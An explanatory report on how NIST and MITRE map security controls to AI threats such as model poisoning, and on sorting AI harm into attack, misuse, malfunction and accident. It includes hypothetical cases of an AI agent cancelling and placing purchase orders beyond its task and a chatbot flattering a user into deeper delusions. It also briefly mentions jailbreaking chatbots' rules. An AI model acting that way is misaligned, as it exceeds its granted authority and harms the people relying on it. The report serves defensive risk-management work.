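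To assess AC-06 for the model, the assessor asks which permissions each group of users has and whether any group has more than it needs. SAFE-AI supplies an expected answer with blanks for the organisation's details. A completed answer records what the organisation says it has done, so the assessor still has to check it against the user accounts.

Some expected answers are easier for an assessor to check. Under SI-04, System Monitoring, the expected answer on detecting poisoned data is to prepare test cases with answers that people have established, run the model on them, investigate any results that differ, trace the source and alert the security office. An assessor can ask to see the test cases and the latest results.

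If a supplier hosts the AI service, the organisation must also work out which parts of each control the supplier carries out. Kressel and colleagues expect most controls on AI services to be split between the two.

SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls and enhancements as potentially affected by AI. Its table lists 78 of these in the moderate baseline, 7 only in the high baseline and 15 in no baseline. An organisation that has implemented the moderate baseline would therefore have 78 to re-examine and 22 to consider adding. One of the 22 is SI-20, Tainting, which puts traceable marks in a model or its data so that the owner can tell if someone has taken them. None of the 100 comes from the Incident Response family, even though SAFE-AI advises organisations to share information about attacks with incident databases, which is a reason not to treat the list as complete.

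### One threat through two mappings

NIST staff and MITRE have both matched controls to model poisoning. In their slides, Pillitteri and Vassilev of NIST listed eleven controls as a "notional example". The model poisoning row in MITRE's SAFE-AI has only one, SR-03 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes), which applies to the model.

Most of the other ten are elsewhere in SAFE-AI. The table gives one row for each, though several appear in more.

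| Control on NIST's slide | A SAFE-AI row that includes it |
|---|---|
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Loss of models |
| CM-02, Baseline Configuration | AI bias |
| CM-03, Configuration Change Control | Configuration errors |
| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | Backdoor and malware insertion |
| SC-32, System Partitioning | None |
| SI-03, Malicious Code Protection | Backdoor and malware insertion |
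| SI-04, System Monitoring | Data poisoning |
| SI-07, Software, Firmware and Information Integrity | Backdoor and malware insertion |
| SI-07(01), Integrity Checks | None |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | Data poisoning |
| SR-03, Supply Chain Controls and Processes | Model poisoning |

Much of the difference comes from how broadly each team defined the threat. Pillitteri and Vassilev put back doors and degraded performance under model poisoning. Kressel and colleagues have separate rows for back doors, poisoned data, lost models and infiltrated supply chains, so each row needs fewer controls.

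The teams may also have had different routes of attack in mind. SR-03 is a good match for attacks in which someone poisons a model before the organisation obtains it, and the SAFE-AI question for this control is how the organisation tracks the model's chain of custody. Kressel and colleagues expect most organisations to acquire their large language models from others because training one is expensive. The NIST list also has controls against tampering after the model arrives, such as AC-06 and CM-03.

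But the SAFE-AI row also looks incomplete when compared with its own text, and Kressel and colleagues probably meant to include more controls. In the row's paragraph of concern, SAFE-AI recommends restricting access to models and data, testing continually, and recording what normal data and performance look like. SR-03 does none of these things. In the note on residual risk, SAFE-AI warns that access controls cannot eliminate the insider threat, although the row contains no access control.

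An organisation shouldn't conclude from the comparison that one control is enough, or that eleven are eleven times better. It should work out how an attacker could poison its particular model and then look for a control on each route. The factory might find four:

- A supplier delivers a model that is already poisoned. SR-03 addresses this.
- An employee overwrites the model. AC-06 limits who can do so, and CM-03 requires approval for the change.
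- An intruder replaces the model file in storage. SI-07 can reveal the replacement.
- Someone feeds false readings into the archive. SI-10 can reject readings that are impossible.

If the factory trained its own model and followed only the SAFE-AI row, three of these routes would stay open. If it used all eleven controls, the last route could still be a problem, because SI-10 would let through a false reading within the normal range. Writing down the route each control should block would expose both problems and show which controls the factory had chosen without a reason.

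### What a match can mean

*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) gives a simple example of a match from ordinary cybersecurity. The control AC-7 limits consecutive failed logins, and it mitigates "brute force", an ATT&CK technique in which an attacker guesses passwords repeatedly. Someone who makes this match could be claiming any of four things.

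| Claim | In the case of AC-7 | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The control is relevant | A login limit has something to do with password guessing | An informed judgement |
| It can reduce the threat | A limit of five attempts would interrupt a program that tries thousands of passwords on one account | An explanation of how the control interferes with the attack |
| It does so when properly implemented | The limit on this system stops guessing attempts | A test on the working system |
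| It reduces risk by a known amount | The limit prevents, say, 40% of successful break-ins | A comparison of results with and without the control |

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it, and people can move from one to another without noticing. AC-7 can interrupt a program that keeps guessing passwords for one account. But an attacker who tries a single common password on thousands of accounts may never reach the limit on any of them. The match is still correct, although AC-7 would do little for a company that faced mostly this kind of guessing.

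The AI mappings mainly support the claim that a control is relevant. Kressel and colleagues accurately call their 100 controls "potentially AI-affected", and Pillitteri and Vassilev's column heading, "Potential Controls to Manage Risk", is also accurate. Some SAFE-AI concerns, such as the one about write access to a model, explain how a remedy would hinder an attacker, so they also support the claim that a control can reduce the threat. NIST gives no such explanation with its attack codes.

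### The crosswalk from ATT&CK to SP 800-53

The best-documented mapping to SP 800-53 covers ordinary attacks rather than attacks on AI. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group connected with MITRE, built it to show defenders how the controls they use relate to the techniques in ATT&CK. The mapping had more than 6,300 matches when MITRE announced it.

ATT&CK includes advice on mitigating many of its techniques. According to Rahman and Williams, the Center's analysts read that advice and judged which SP 800-53 controls correspond to it. A match therefore means that the control does something MITRE recommends against the technique, which supports the claim that the control can reduce the threat. Rahman and Williams point out that the crosswalk cannot show whether the control stops the technique fully or only partly, or whether it needs other controls to work.

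Some controls match many techniques. One version of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's matches has 1,075 for 18 access controls, an average of about 60 each, and 946 for eight configuration controls, an average of about 118 each. A control with that many matches is useful in general, but any one match does little to help an organisation decide whether the control is a good defence against a particular attack.

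A missing match in the crosswalk can mean that a control doesn't help, or that the analysts never considered it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE* excludes nine of the 20 control families, including Audit and Accountability, Incident Response and Personnel Security. It also excludes controls that only monitor attackers, physical measures such as locked rooms, and all control enhancements. The analysts wanted technical and operational controls that prevent or interrupt an attack, which is a reasonable aim for a first mapping.

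Kressel and colleagues had a broader idea of what counts as a match. Seventeen of their 100 controls, including those for logging events and running an insider threat programme, belong to families that the crosswalk leaves out. The Center excluded logging from the start, but an organisation comparing the two mappings could mistake that exclusion for a disagreement.

Rahman and Williams used the crosswalk to measure how much of ATT&CK the catalogue covers. They combined 298 controls from SP 800-53 with 188 techniques and with records of which techniques 669 adversaries (125 criminal groups and 544 pieces of malware) had used. They found that 101 controls matched at least one technique and that 53 techniques matched no control. A set of 20 controls covered 134 of the 135 techniques that had a match.

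Rahman and Williams describe the 101 controls as the only ones that can mitigate the techniques, but the crosswalk doesn't support that claim because many of the other 197 were outside its scope. Similarly, the lack of a matched control for 53 techniques doesn't show that no control would help. Most of these techniques help attackers get past defences or explore a system, and monitoring may be among the better responses to them. Rahman and Williams sensibly recommend that an organisation without any controls start with the set of 20. The figures date from 2022 and are based on an older version of ATT&CK.

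### From a match to an amount of risk

Rahman and Williams also calculated a score for the risk that each control mitigates. They first estimated the risk of each technique:

risk = likelihood × severity

Likelihood is the share of known adversaries that use the technique. Severity depends on how many tactics attackers combine it with and how often they do so:

severity = C × e^(−h/8)

Here C is the number of those tactics, and h is the average of 1 − p, where p is the likelihood of each combination. In the paper's example, two criminal groups both run commands on a victim's computer. They combine this technique with four tactics, and each combination has a likelihood of 0.5. So C is 4, h is 0.5, and the severity is about 3.76. Since both groups use the technique, its likelihood is 1 and its risk is also 3.76. Phishing has a likelihood of 0.5 and a severity of 1, so its risk is 0.5. A control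 that matches both techniques scores 4.26.

The score can help an organisation decide which controls to look at first. It can't show how much risk they remove, because the formula doesn't include how well a control works. A control that blocked 1% of malicious commands would score the same as one that blocked 99%. Severity is also an assumption about the attacker's options and doesn't measure money lost or people harmed.

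According to FedRAMP's *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*, a US government team called govCAR directly scored the controls in the SP 800-53 baseline against a National Security Agency list of threats in 2019 and 2020, then updated the scores for Revision 5 and ATT&CK in 2021. The team wanted to help agencies and cloud providers prioritize controls that work against current threats. Such scores can be used to rank controls consistently. To estimate how much a control reduces risk, someone would still have to compare its score with what happens to systems that have the control and systems that lack it.

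*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes estimating AI risk in money. An organisation would estimate how often each kind of incident happens and how much it costs, then estimate how much a control reduces either figure. Suppose the factory expects one serious poisoning incident every ten years at a cost of $2 million, or $200,000 a year on average. If separate accounts halved the frequency, they would be worth $100,000 a year.

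This is a clear way to reason about spending, and it makes the organisation state its assumptions, but the result depends on the assumed halving. Huwyler would take such values from experts and historical data, and he notes that ordinary vulnerability databases do not record how often AI models fail in ways such as inventing facts. He tested his categories by sorting 133 reported AI incidents into them, and all of them fitted. This is some evidence that the categories are broad enough, but not that any control works.

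AC-06 limits each account to the access its tasks need. NIST's assessment guidelines and the SAFE-AI questions can both help an organisation check whether it has implemented this control as it intended. To find out whether the control stops poisoning on a working system, someone has to attempt the attack. An assessor may correctly report that every account meets the limit, even though an intruder could still poison the model through the account that loads new sensor readings.

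### Automated mapping

Mappings take a lot of expert time, and both the attacks and the catalogues change. Jon Baker, then director of research and development at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which built the crosswalk, warned that mappings are "often error prone and difficult to maintain", according to Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls*. Several researchers have therefore tried to automate parts of the work.

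*SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026), a student project at the University of Ottawa, describes a program that turns a description of a system into a ranked list of SP 800-53 controls. The program looks up known flaws in the system's software, predicts which ATT&CK techniques an attacker could use through each flaw, and recommends controls against those techniques. Radaideh and Khreis tried it on an invented hospital gateway with nine software components and 199 known flaws.

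Radaideh and Khreis tested the last step on 94 techniques with six language-processing methods. The best was SecureBERT, a language model trained on security texts. Its first suggestion was right for 45% of the techniques, and at least one of its first ten was right for 80%. The corresponding figures for a simple method that compares words were 3% and 40%. Further training on the crosswalk made SecureBERT worse, which they attribute to the small amount of data.

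The test counted a suggestion as right if it was in the Center's crosswalk, so it measured how well a program can reproduce the analysts' judgements. A program that found a useful control the analysts had missed would lose marks. Radaideh and Khreis also attribute perfect precision to looking up a technique in the crosswalk, which is inevitable because the crosswalk is also the answer key. They recommend that human analysts review the results.

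The previous step, matching flaws to attack techniques, was harder. Gemma-4 26B, a general-purpose language model, ranked a correct technique first for 52% of 419 known flaws. Choosing the wrong technique can lead to a control that matches the technique but addresses an attack the system does not face.

Other researchers have had similar trouble recognising techniques. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on language models and honeypots (decoy systems that record what attackers do), describes a tool that labels attackers' behaviour with ATT&CK techniques. On real attack data, about a quarter of the tool's labels were wrong, and it missed about a third of the correct ones. The survey also quotes Jiang and colleagues, who call this kind of mapping "resource-intensive" and "subjective".

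*Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tests programs that extract techniques from reports on attack campaigns, and warns that when a program misses a technique, the organisation may also miss the controls against it. It links techniques to controls using a mapping by Hamer and colleagues between ATT&CK and 73 software supply chain controls. Their data contain 4,453 candidate pairs for 198 techniques. Hamer and colleagues cross-checked the matches for 97 of these techniques with four mapping strategies, and *Beyond Single Reports* treats only those as confirmed.

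This kind of cross-checking would improve the AI mappings too. A match that four methods produce independently is less likely to depend on one analyst's habits. But it is still a judgement about what a control can do, and all four methods could be wrong in the same way.

### What remains to be measured for AI overlays

No one could have tested a finished COSAiS overlay, because NIST has not yet issued one, even as a draft. SAFE-AI has been available since April 2025, but Kressel and colleagues report no trial of its controls. The studies of ATT&CK are no substitute, because they concern ordinary attacks and mostly analyse the mappings themselves.

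No measurement yet shows how far experts agree on which controls match an attack. The results for model poisoning suggest that they might differ a lot, but that comparison involved different definitions and an example that NIST never meant as final. A fair trial would give two teams the same attack, definition and system description, have them match controls independently, and count the differences between their choices. NIST could run it fairly cheaply with the reviewers who already comment on its drafts.

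Another question is whether the controls make attacks fail. Researchers could set up two copies of the factory's system, one with the moderate baseline and one with the overlay as well, and give red teams equal time to poison each model. The difference in the teams' success rates would be an estimate of what the overlay adds. Researchers would need several teams, because one unusually skilled attacker could decide the result.

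NIST's guidance under AC-06 on separate identities would suit a smaller trial, with a shared account in one copy and separate accounts in the other. If intruders could corrupt the next model only in the first copy, NIST would have a strong reason to move the guidance into the control text. The finding would apply only to poisoning by that route. Prompt injection would need its own trial, since an attacker can attempt it without an account.

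## Harm with and without an attacker

Red-team trials would measure how well an overlay stops attacks. But the factory's model can also miss a failing pump when nobody has tampered with it, and the pump could injure a worker. People use terms such as "attack", "misuse" and "accident" loosely, so these terms need definitions before anyone can ask which kinds of event an overlay covers.

### Four kinds of harm

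Three questions separate the kinds of harm: who intends it, who or what suffers it, and whether the system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability.

An attack is a deliberate act to compromise the AI system itself, such as poisoning its training data. Misuse is the use of a working system in a way that harms others or falls outside the system's purpose. A malfunction is harmful behaviour by the system that no attacker caused and no user sought. An accident is a human mistake, equipment failure or natural event that damages the system or exposes its information. Many writers also call a model's own errors accidents, but the remedies differ, since a backup helps after a flood but doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice.

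| Kind | Who intends harm | Who or what suffers it | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attacker | The AI system first, then often the people who rely on it | Yes, if the attack succeeds |
| Misuse | Usually the user | Mostly other people | Not in the AI system |
| Malfunction | Nobody | People affected by what the system does | Usually not |
| Accident | Nobody | The system or its data first, then often people | Often |

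A system can malfunction without anything breaking. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a scheduling program that Starbucks used to match its employees' shifts to the expected number of customers. The program did what its designers wanted, but employees got their shifts at short notice and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls this "integration harm" and separates it from AI failure, where the system makes an error, but both count as malfunctions here.

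A model can make a wrong prediction without anyone having improperly altered anything, so an error is not in itself a loss of integrity. For example, a model that learned from too few examples may err even though it is exactly as its developers left it. If every error counted as a loss of integrity, the last column of the table could no longer separate attacks from malfunctions.

The word "usually" in the row for misuse allows for people who mean no harm, such as a student who gets a chatbot to do their homework. Harm from this kind of misuse is non-adversarial, as is harm from malfunctions and accidents. Fraud is different because the user intends the harm, even though nobody attacks the AI system.

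### Cases that fit badly

Suppose an intruder plants false readings in the factory's archive in March, and the model trained on them misses a pump failure in September. By then the intruder is gone and staff see what looks like an ordinary error, but it is still an attack because a deliberate act caused the harm. If the same model misses a failure for reasons unrelated to the planted readings, that is a malfunction. Staff may not be able to tell the two apart. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a set of slides from the technology investor In-Q-Tel, warns that finding the cause can take weeks and advises organisations to decide before deployment what they will do with the system in the meantime.

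A chatbot can do harm by being agreeable. Suppose a man tells it that his neighbours are sending him coded messages, and it helps him find more. He wanted agreement but didn't seek the harm, so this is a malfunction. Whether "nobody" intended the harm is harder to settle, because Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle. A company that knew its chatbot encouraged delusions and released it anyway would fall in that middle range.

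A fraudster who clones a voice with an ordinary speech generator is misusing it. The generator works as designed, and its model and data are intact. A second fraudster, who first has to trick the generator into ignoring a rule against imitating real people, attacks the system and then misuses it. Both do the same harm to their victims, but NIST's attack taxonomy includes getting round a model's restrictions, so a COSAiS overlay based on that taxonomy could have controls against the second fraudster and none selected for the first.

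In the last case, an engineer sets up an AI agent to schedule maintenance and accidentally lets it change purchase orders. To avoid a delay, the agent cancels one order and places another. The engineer's mistake is an accident. The agent's behaviour is a malfunction of the kind called an uninstructed action, which neither its operator nor any adversary directed. The purchase records also lose their integrity without an attacker. AC-06, Least Privilege, could have prevented this by keeping the agent out of the purchasing system, so a control that NIST matched to poisoning can also limit harm that nobody intended.

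### NIST's two categories

NIST has proposed a simpler division of AI incidents into two categories. The US government's AI Action Plan tasked it with bringing AI into the standards and practices that incident response teams use, and it held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed the categories there in *AI Incident Management*.

The first category, "AI Under Attack", covers cases where an adversary compromises an AI system's security, such as through prompt injection, model theft or data poisoning. The second, "Misuse or malfunction", covers harm caused by an AI system's use or failure without any compromise of its security. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include help with making a biological weapon and a state's use of many accounts to run cyberattacks. Under malfunction they list invented facts, failures in critical infrastructure, and flattery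 that encourages delusions or self-harm. NIST plans separate guidance on responding to each category.

The second category covers both the fraudster and the agreeable chatbot, and there is a practical reason to group them. A security team watches for intruders, stolen files and altered records, but either case can occur without any of these. Often the first sign is a complaint from someone outside the organisation. The people who receive it may not know whether a user intended the harm, and a shared category lets them start work before they find out.

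The grouping is much less useful for choosing controls. Against a fraudster, a company can close the account, keep the evidence and look for others using the same method. Closing the account of the man with the delusion would leave the chatbot just as likely to encourage the next person, so the company needs to change the model or how it handles such conversations. Unlike a malfunction, a fraudster will also look for a way round each new restriction. Hoffmann makes the related point that a known attacker or malicious user gives defenders a specific target, while unintentional harm often needs several measures and more people to carry them out.

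Some incidents also fit neither category, or both. Suppose an employee accidentally puts the training data on a public website. The second category doesn't apply because the data have lost their confidentiality, and the heading of the first requires an adversary, but there was none. However, the working definition under that heading covers any threat to security "without lawful authority", which might cover the leak. Raunak and Cihon also count training an uncensored model on another model's answers as misuse, but this is close to model theft, which is in the first category.

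The proposal is a sketch for discussion, so such gaps are unsurprising. NIST's stated scope for the second category matters more. Guidance in that category would focus on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", and the examples do not include biased decisions. A hiring model that unfairly rejects applicants is malfunctioning, but that failure could be a low priority under both COSAiS and the new work.

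### An older list with more causes

NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30) lists four kinds of threat source, only one of which involves an attacker.

| Threat source | Example at the factory | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | A competitor's agent overwrites the model | Attack |
| Accidental | An engineer deletes the archive of sensor readings | Accident |
| Structural | A worn-out disk fails and the archive is lost | Accident |
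| Environmental | A flood shuts down the server | Accident |

Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the guide gives misconfigured firewall rules as an example of the accidental type. The engineer who gave the maintenance agent too much access would also fit this type.

Different sources can cause the same event. In NIST's example, a server goes offline because of an attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. A spare server could help with several of these, and the organisation can switch to it without knowing the cause. But under NIST's guidance, the organisation estimates the likelihood of an attack from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, while for other sources it can use historical evidence and other data. NIST also warns of "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a control by changing their timing, target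 or method.

COSAiS starts only from attacks, so it uses a narrower range of causes than NIST's own older guide. An organisation could still combine the two by asking, for each attack in an overlay, whether a mistake or fault could have the same effect. For example, an intruder or a broken sensor can put false readings in the factory's archive, and a check for impossible values may catch them in either case.

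This would not bring in every malfunction. SP 800-30 covers many causes of harm, but it counts something as a threat only if the harm comes through unauthorised access, destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. A deleted archive meets this definition, but a model that misses a failing pump while all its data are intact does not. Neither does voice cloning when the voice generator is working properly.

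### Safety and security

Researchers often describe the same divide as one between AI safety and AI security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by whether harm is intended. It compares AI to a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which the receiver recalculates to detect accidental changes. But an adversary who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

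The comparison shows why a safeguard against accidents may fail against an attacker. The comparison is less helpful for misuse, which Lin and colleagues place on both sides. They count a user's reliance on wrong medical advice as misuse in the safety sense, and prompt injection to get round a filter as misuse in the security sense. The fraudster with the ordinary speech generator intends harm, so by their test this is not a safety problem. It is not a security problem by their definition either, because he hasn't attacked the system.

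Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, handle this case better because they ask what needs protection separately from whether there is an adversary. Safety work has traditionally protected the outside world from the system and mostly considered unintended failures, while security work has traditionally protected the system from malicious people. But the outside world can also need protection from an adversary, as it does with the fraudster.

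Qi and colleagues also trace how a security failure leads to a safety failure. An attack compromises the system, the system behaves abnormally, and people get hurt. The poisoned pump model follows this path. Intent can also be unclear. Some people feed a chatbot hostile input out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

Safety and security also call for different calculations. Let L(d, x) be the loss when a system with design d meets condition x. In simplified form:

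safety: choose d to minimise the average of L(d, x) over the conditions that normally occur

security: choose d to minimise the largest L(d, x) that an attacker can bring about

Qi and colleagues describe a failure that happens by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger every time. If the factory's model had such a flaw and made 1,000 predictions a day, staff would expect to see the failure about once in three years. They might reasonably accept that risk, but an intruder who controlled the sensor readings could cause the failure every day.

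Safeguards therefore need testing against both kinds of threat. Qi and colleagues argue that measures which determined attackers can bypass may still reduce accidental harm, so one successful attack doesn't make them worthless. A safeguard that works against one kind of threat can also fail against the other. US medical device makers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation in 2022 required them to do so. Their safety processes had not reliably covered attacks, which is some reason to doubt that processes built around attacks will cover accidental harm.

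### How common each kind is

Brennen reports a 2021 analysis by In-Q-Tel and the law firm BNH.AI. Of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% "did not involve an attacker", which leaves about eight that did.

The figure comes from incidents that the media had reported. A car crash or a biased decision has victims who may talk to journalists, but a company whose model has been copied may never find out, and can keep quiet if it does. The period covered also ended before ChatGPT and similar tools made it easy for millions of people to generate text and images and imitate voices. Brennen's examples of intentional incidents, such as back doors and data poisoning, are all attacks on AI systems, so it is unclear how the analysis treated incidents in which people used AI to harm others.

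Newer figures come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection that also relies heavily on press reports. Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200 of its incidents and linked 89, or about 45%, to AI failures. Given the sample size, the share in the whole database is probably within seven percentage points of that. Another 48 involved either misuse or systems built to do harm, such as apps that make fake nude images, but she lacked the information to tell which. An incident could have more than one cause. Most incidents arose from unintentional causes.

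The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies the whole database and gets a higher share of deliberate harm. According to one edition of its *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of incidents were intentional, and another page from the repository puts the share at about half. The same edition attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. A language model assigns the labels. The project says the model agrees with human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other, but describes the article behind this claim as forthcoming.

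The intentional share of about half and the In-Q-Tel figure measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. According to the AI Incident Database, the MIT scheme's causal labels record who or what caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. None of these labels separates an attack on an AI system from harm that someone did with one. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious incidents in the tracker, or 77%. In most of these cases, the AI probably worked as the perpetrator wanted.

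Attacks on AI systems are therefore likely to be a small part of both collections. Hoffmann found that most of the attacks in the database were experiments that caused no real-world harm, and the harmful ones often involved tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, misuse in the form of fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to unreliable or incapable systems fell.

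### Why incident counts do not measure risk

These figures show that AI has harmed people many times without an attack on the system. They do not show how likely any kind of harm is, because nobody knows how often people used the systems without trouble. Suppose one tool causes ten incidents in a million uses and another causes two in 10,000. The first causes more incidents, but the second is 20 times as likely to cause one per use. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, told The Independent that AI systems are getting safer each year, but that incidents are still rising sharply, partly because people keep finding new uses for the systems.

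Counts also don't measure severity. One entry may concern a family that lost its savings to a voice-cloning scam, while another may concern a whole public programme, such as the one in Arkansas where, according to Hoffmann, an algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people enrolled. Some harms, such as the effect on pupils of relying too much on AI, never become entries because they build up slowly.

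Changes over time are also hard to interpret. TIME reports that incidents involving "ChatGPT psychosis" rose in 2025 while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. Discrimination may have become rarer, or journalists may have moved on to a newer subject. The database also logs some incidents late. Atherton (2025) notes in *AI Incident Roundup* that the 101 entries added between August and October 2025 included events that came to light only after a delay.

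Press reports rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examines 962 incidents from the database and accepts the criticism that the database's reliance on the media makes it a poor source of technical lessons, though a useful one on how companies, victims and lawmakers respond. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University also criticises the reliance on second-hand accounts in an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for the May workshop. She recommends a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports. Such a database would give a much better picture of malfunctions, particularly if companies also had to report how much people use each system.

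Better records would help less with attacks, because attackers adapt. The factory can compare its model's predictions with the pumps that later broke down. If the model missed four of the last 50 failures, engineers can estimate that it will miss about 8% of future ones, as long as the pumps and their use stay much the same. But if nobody has ever poisoned the model, engineers have little basis for predicting what an intruder could do.

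## Do AI overlays cover errors, bias and malfunction?

Engineers who know how often the factory's model misses a failing pump still need controls that make it miss fewer. NIST develops its AI overlays from a list of attacks, so an overlay may seem the wrong place to look. But there is a reasonable argument that overlays can also cover non-adversarial harm, which is harm that arises though nobody attacks the system or intends the harm:

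- The SP 800-53 catalogue already addresses human error, natural disasters and structural failures as well as attacks.
- Many of its controls work on an effect whatever caused it. Examples are change control, testing, fail-safe procedures and recovery.
- An overlay may modify controls or add new ones.
- An overlay can therefore cover non-adversarial harm.

The first three statements are true, but with limits. The conclusion is only about what an overlay could contain, which may differ from what NIST has drafted.

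### Damage to a system and harm from a working one

Some SP 800-53 controls involve no attacker. SI-13, Predictable Failure Prevention, deals with parts that wear out. In NIST's example, a part fails after 100 days on average and the organisation sets a limit of 90% of that time, so staff switch to a standby part after 90 days.

Worn-out parts, floods and clerical mistakes mostly do harm by damaging a system or its information. NIST accordingly defines security controls as safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. An AI model can miss a failing pump even when the AI system and its information are undamaged.

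Impact levels have the same limit, because an organisation sets them by rating the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose a company uses a model to screen job applications. It might rate confidentiality moderate, because the applications contain personal details, and rate integrity and availability low. A system that only stored the same applications could get the same ratings, though it never rejects anyone. If the model began to reject twice as many good applicants, the ratings would not change. The company could choose the high baseline as a precaution, but this would mainly strengthen protection against intrusions and outages, and would not add a test of the model's decisions.

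The privacy controls come closer. SI-18 requires an organisation to check that personal information is accurate, relevant, timely and complete, and to correct or delete what is inaccurate or outdated. In the discussion of one enhancement, NIST warns that inaccurate information can lead to "inappropriate decisions or the denial of benefits and services". This harm can occur in a secure system that nobody has attacked. At the recruiting company, SI-18 could catch a program misreading a four-year degree as a two-year one. The check for relevance might also lead the company to ask why the model uses applicants' home addresses.

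But SI-18 applies only to the records, so the model can still weigh the details unfairly even if every application is accurate. The catalogue therefore addresses some harmful decisions, mainly those that result from bad personal information.

### Controls that work whatever the cause

Recovery is the best example of a control that works whatever the cause of the problem. CM-2(3) requires an organisation to keep earlier versions of a system's configuration so that it can return to them. In the draft overlay, NIST (2026) counts models and data pipelines as part of that configuration. If the factory's new model misses more failures than the old one, engineers can restore the old one at once and find out later whether an intruder poisoned the training data or a colleague chose it badly.

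Testing can also find problems that don't involve an attacker. CM-4(1) requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment, looking for effects "due to flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility, or intentional malice". However, the control text limits the search to effects on security and privacy. Under CM-3, Configuration Change Control, these are also the only effects reviewers must explicitly consider before they approve a change. A new version of a model that is just as secure and private but less accurate could therefore pass both controls.

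Change control also starts only when someone proposes a change, but a model's results can get worse while the model stays the same. Suppose a university renames its engineering degree, and its graduates begin to fail the screening because the model does not recognise the new title. The company has changed nothing, so nobody has a reason to carry out an impact analysis.

SI-17, Fail-Safe Procedures, does not depend on a change. It requires an organisation to list the failures it is concerned about and the procedure to follow for each one. NIST suggests procedures such as alerting an operator, restarting the system and shutting it down. Its examples of failures are lost connections, such as those between important parts of a system. The factory could easily list a sensor that stops transmitting.

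Missed pump failures are harder to list, because the model gives no sign when it is wrong. The factory could use its repair records instead. If the model had missed more than three of the last 50 failures, staff would go back to inspecting every pump by hand. SI-17 allows this rule, but it also allows a list that contains only lost connections. A factory with the shorter list would have implemented the control but would have no procedure for a model that keeps missing failures.

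Other controls help against attacks but hardly at all against malfunctions. SI-07 can reveal that someone has changed a model file, but not that the model was poor from the start. SI-15, Information Output Filtering, requires an organisation to check that a program's output matches the expected content. This can catch an attack that makes a database return information it should not, but it would miss an unfair rejection by a screening model, because "reject" is one of the model's expected outputs.

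### Starting from attacks

SP 800-53 does not require organisations to start from attacks when they select controls. NIST describes the controls as independent of the selection process, and accepts selection based on an organisation's mission, the needs of the people involved or the law, as well as on threats. COSAiS starts from attacks because NIST chose a security purpose for it. On the project's status page, NIST describes the overlays as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability "of information and users". Users of the screening system include recruiters but not rejected applicants.

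Overlays can also contain material that the catalogue lacks. NIST allows an overlay to modify controls "to address unique risks", and it has asked reviewers of the draft to suggest new controls. NIST also adds to the catalogue itself, including one control and two enhancements in August 2025. A control on unfair decisions could therefore go into an overlay or into SP 800-53, though a change to the catalogue would first need public review.

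NIST looks for candidate controls by going through its attack taxonomy, which is an obstacle to covering harms without an attacker. The taxonomy has a code for deliberately corrupting the screening model's training data, but none for a company carelessly collecting unrepresentative data, even if the two resulting models reject exactly the same people. The entry for a control against careless data collection would also have an empty attack-code field.

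In practice, NIST has not limited itself to attacks. The entry for SC-05(03) covers a model that overloads its own system by retraining without limit, which NIST calls "self-inflicted". Controls that NIST may add later include automatic voltage controls, environmental alarms and SI-17. Most of these protect availability, so they fit a security overlay even though no attacker is involved.

CM-04, Impact Analyses, is the best evidence in the draft that an overlay can cover malfunctions. In the added discussion, NIST warns that a small configuration change can greatly alter a model's behaviour, "potentially introducing bias, drift or impacting the accuracy of the outputs". Drift is a gradual change in a model's results or in the data it receives. NIST also extends the analysis beyond security and privacy to the model's behaviour and overall risk. A company that followed this advice would check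 for the loss of accuracy that the original control text allows.

Yet the only attack code on this entry is NISTAML.022, the taxonomy's code for evasion. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it, such as by hiding keywords in white text in a job application, which is a different problem from bias after a configuration change. The code may well be provisional, since SC-05(03) concerns denial of service but has the code for copying a model by querying it.

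NIST expects organisations to apply the overlay's controls "on an as-needed basis", so the mismatch could still matter. A company that thinks evasion is unlikely might skip the added guidance for CM-04, which contains the only mention of bias in the eleven entries.

### Bias in SAFE-AI

SAFE-AI explicitly excludes fairness, equity, explainability and reliability because Kressel and colleagues do not consider them directly related to security. They do accept that accidental and unintended threats can have consequences similar to those of attacks, and that a defence of AI systems should address such threats.

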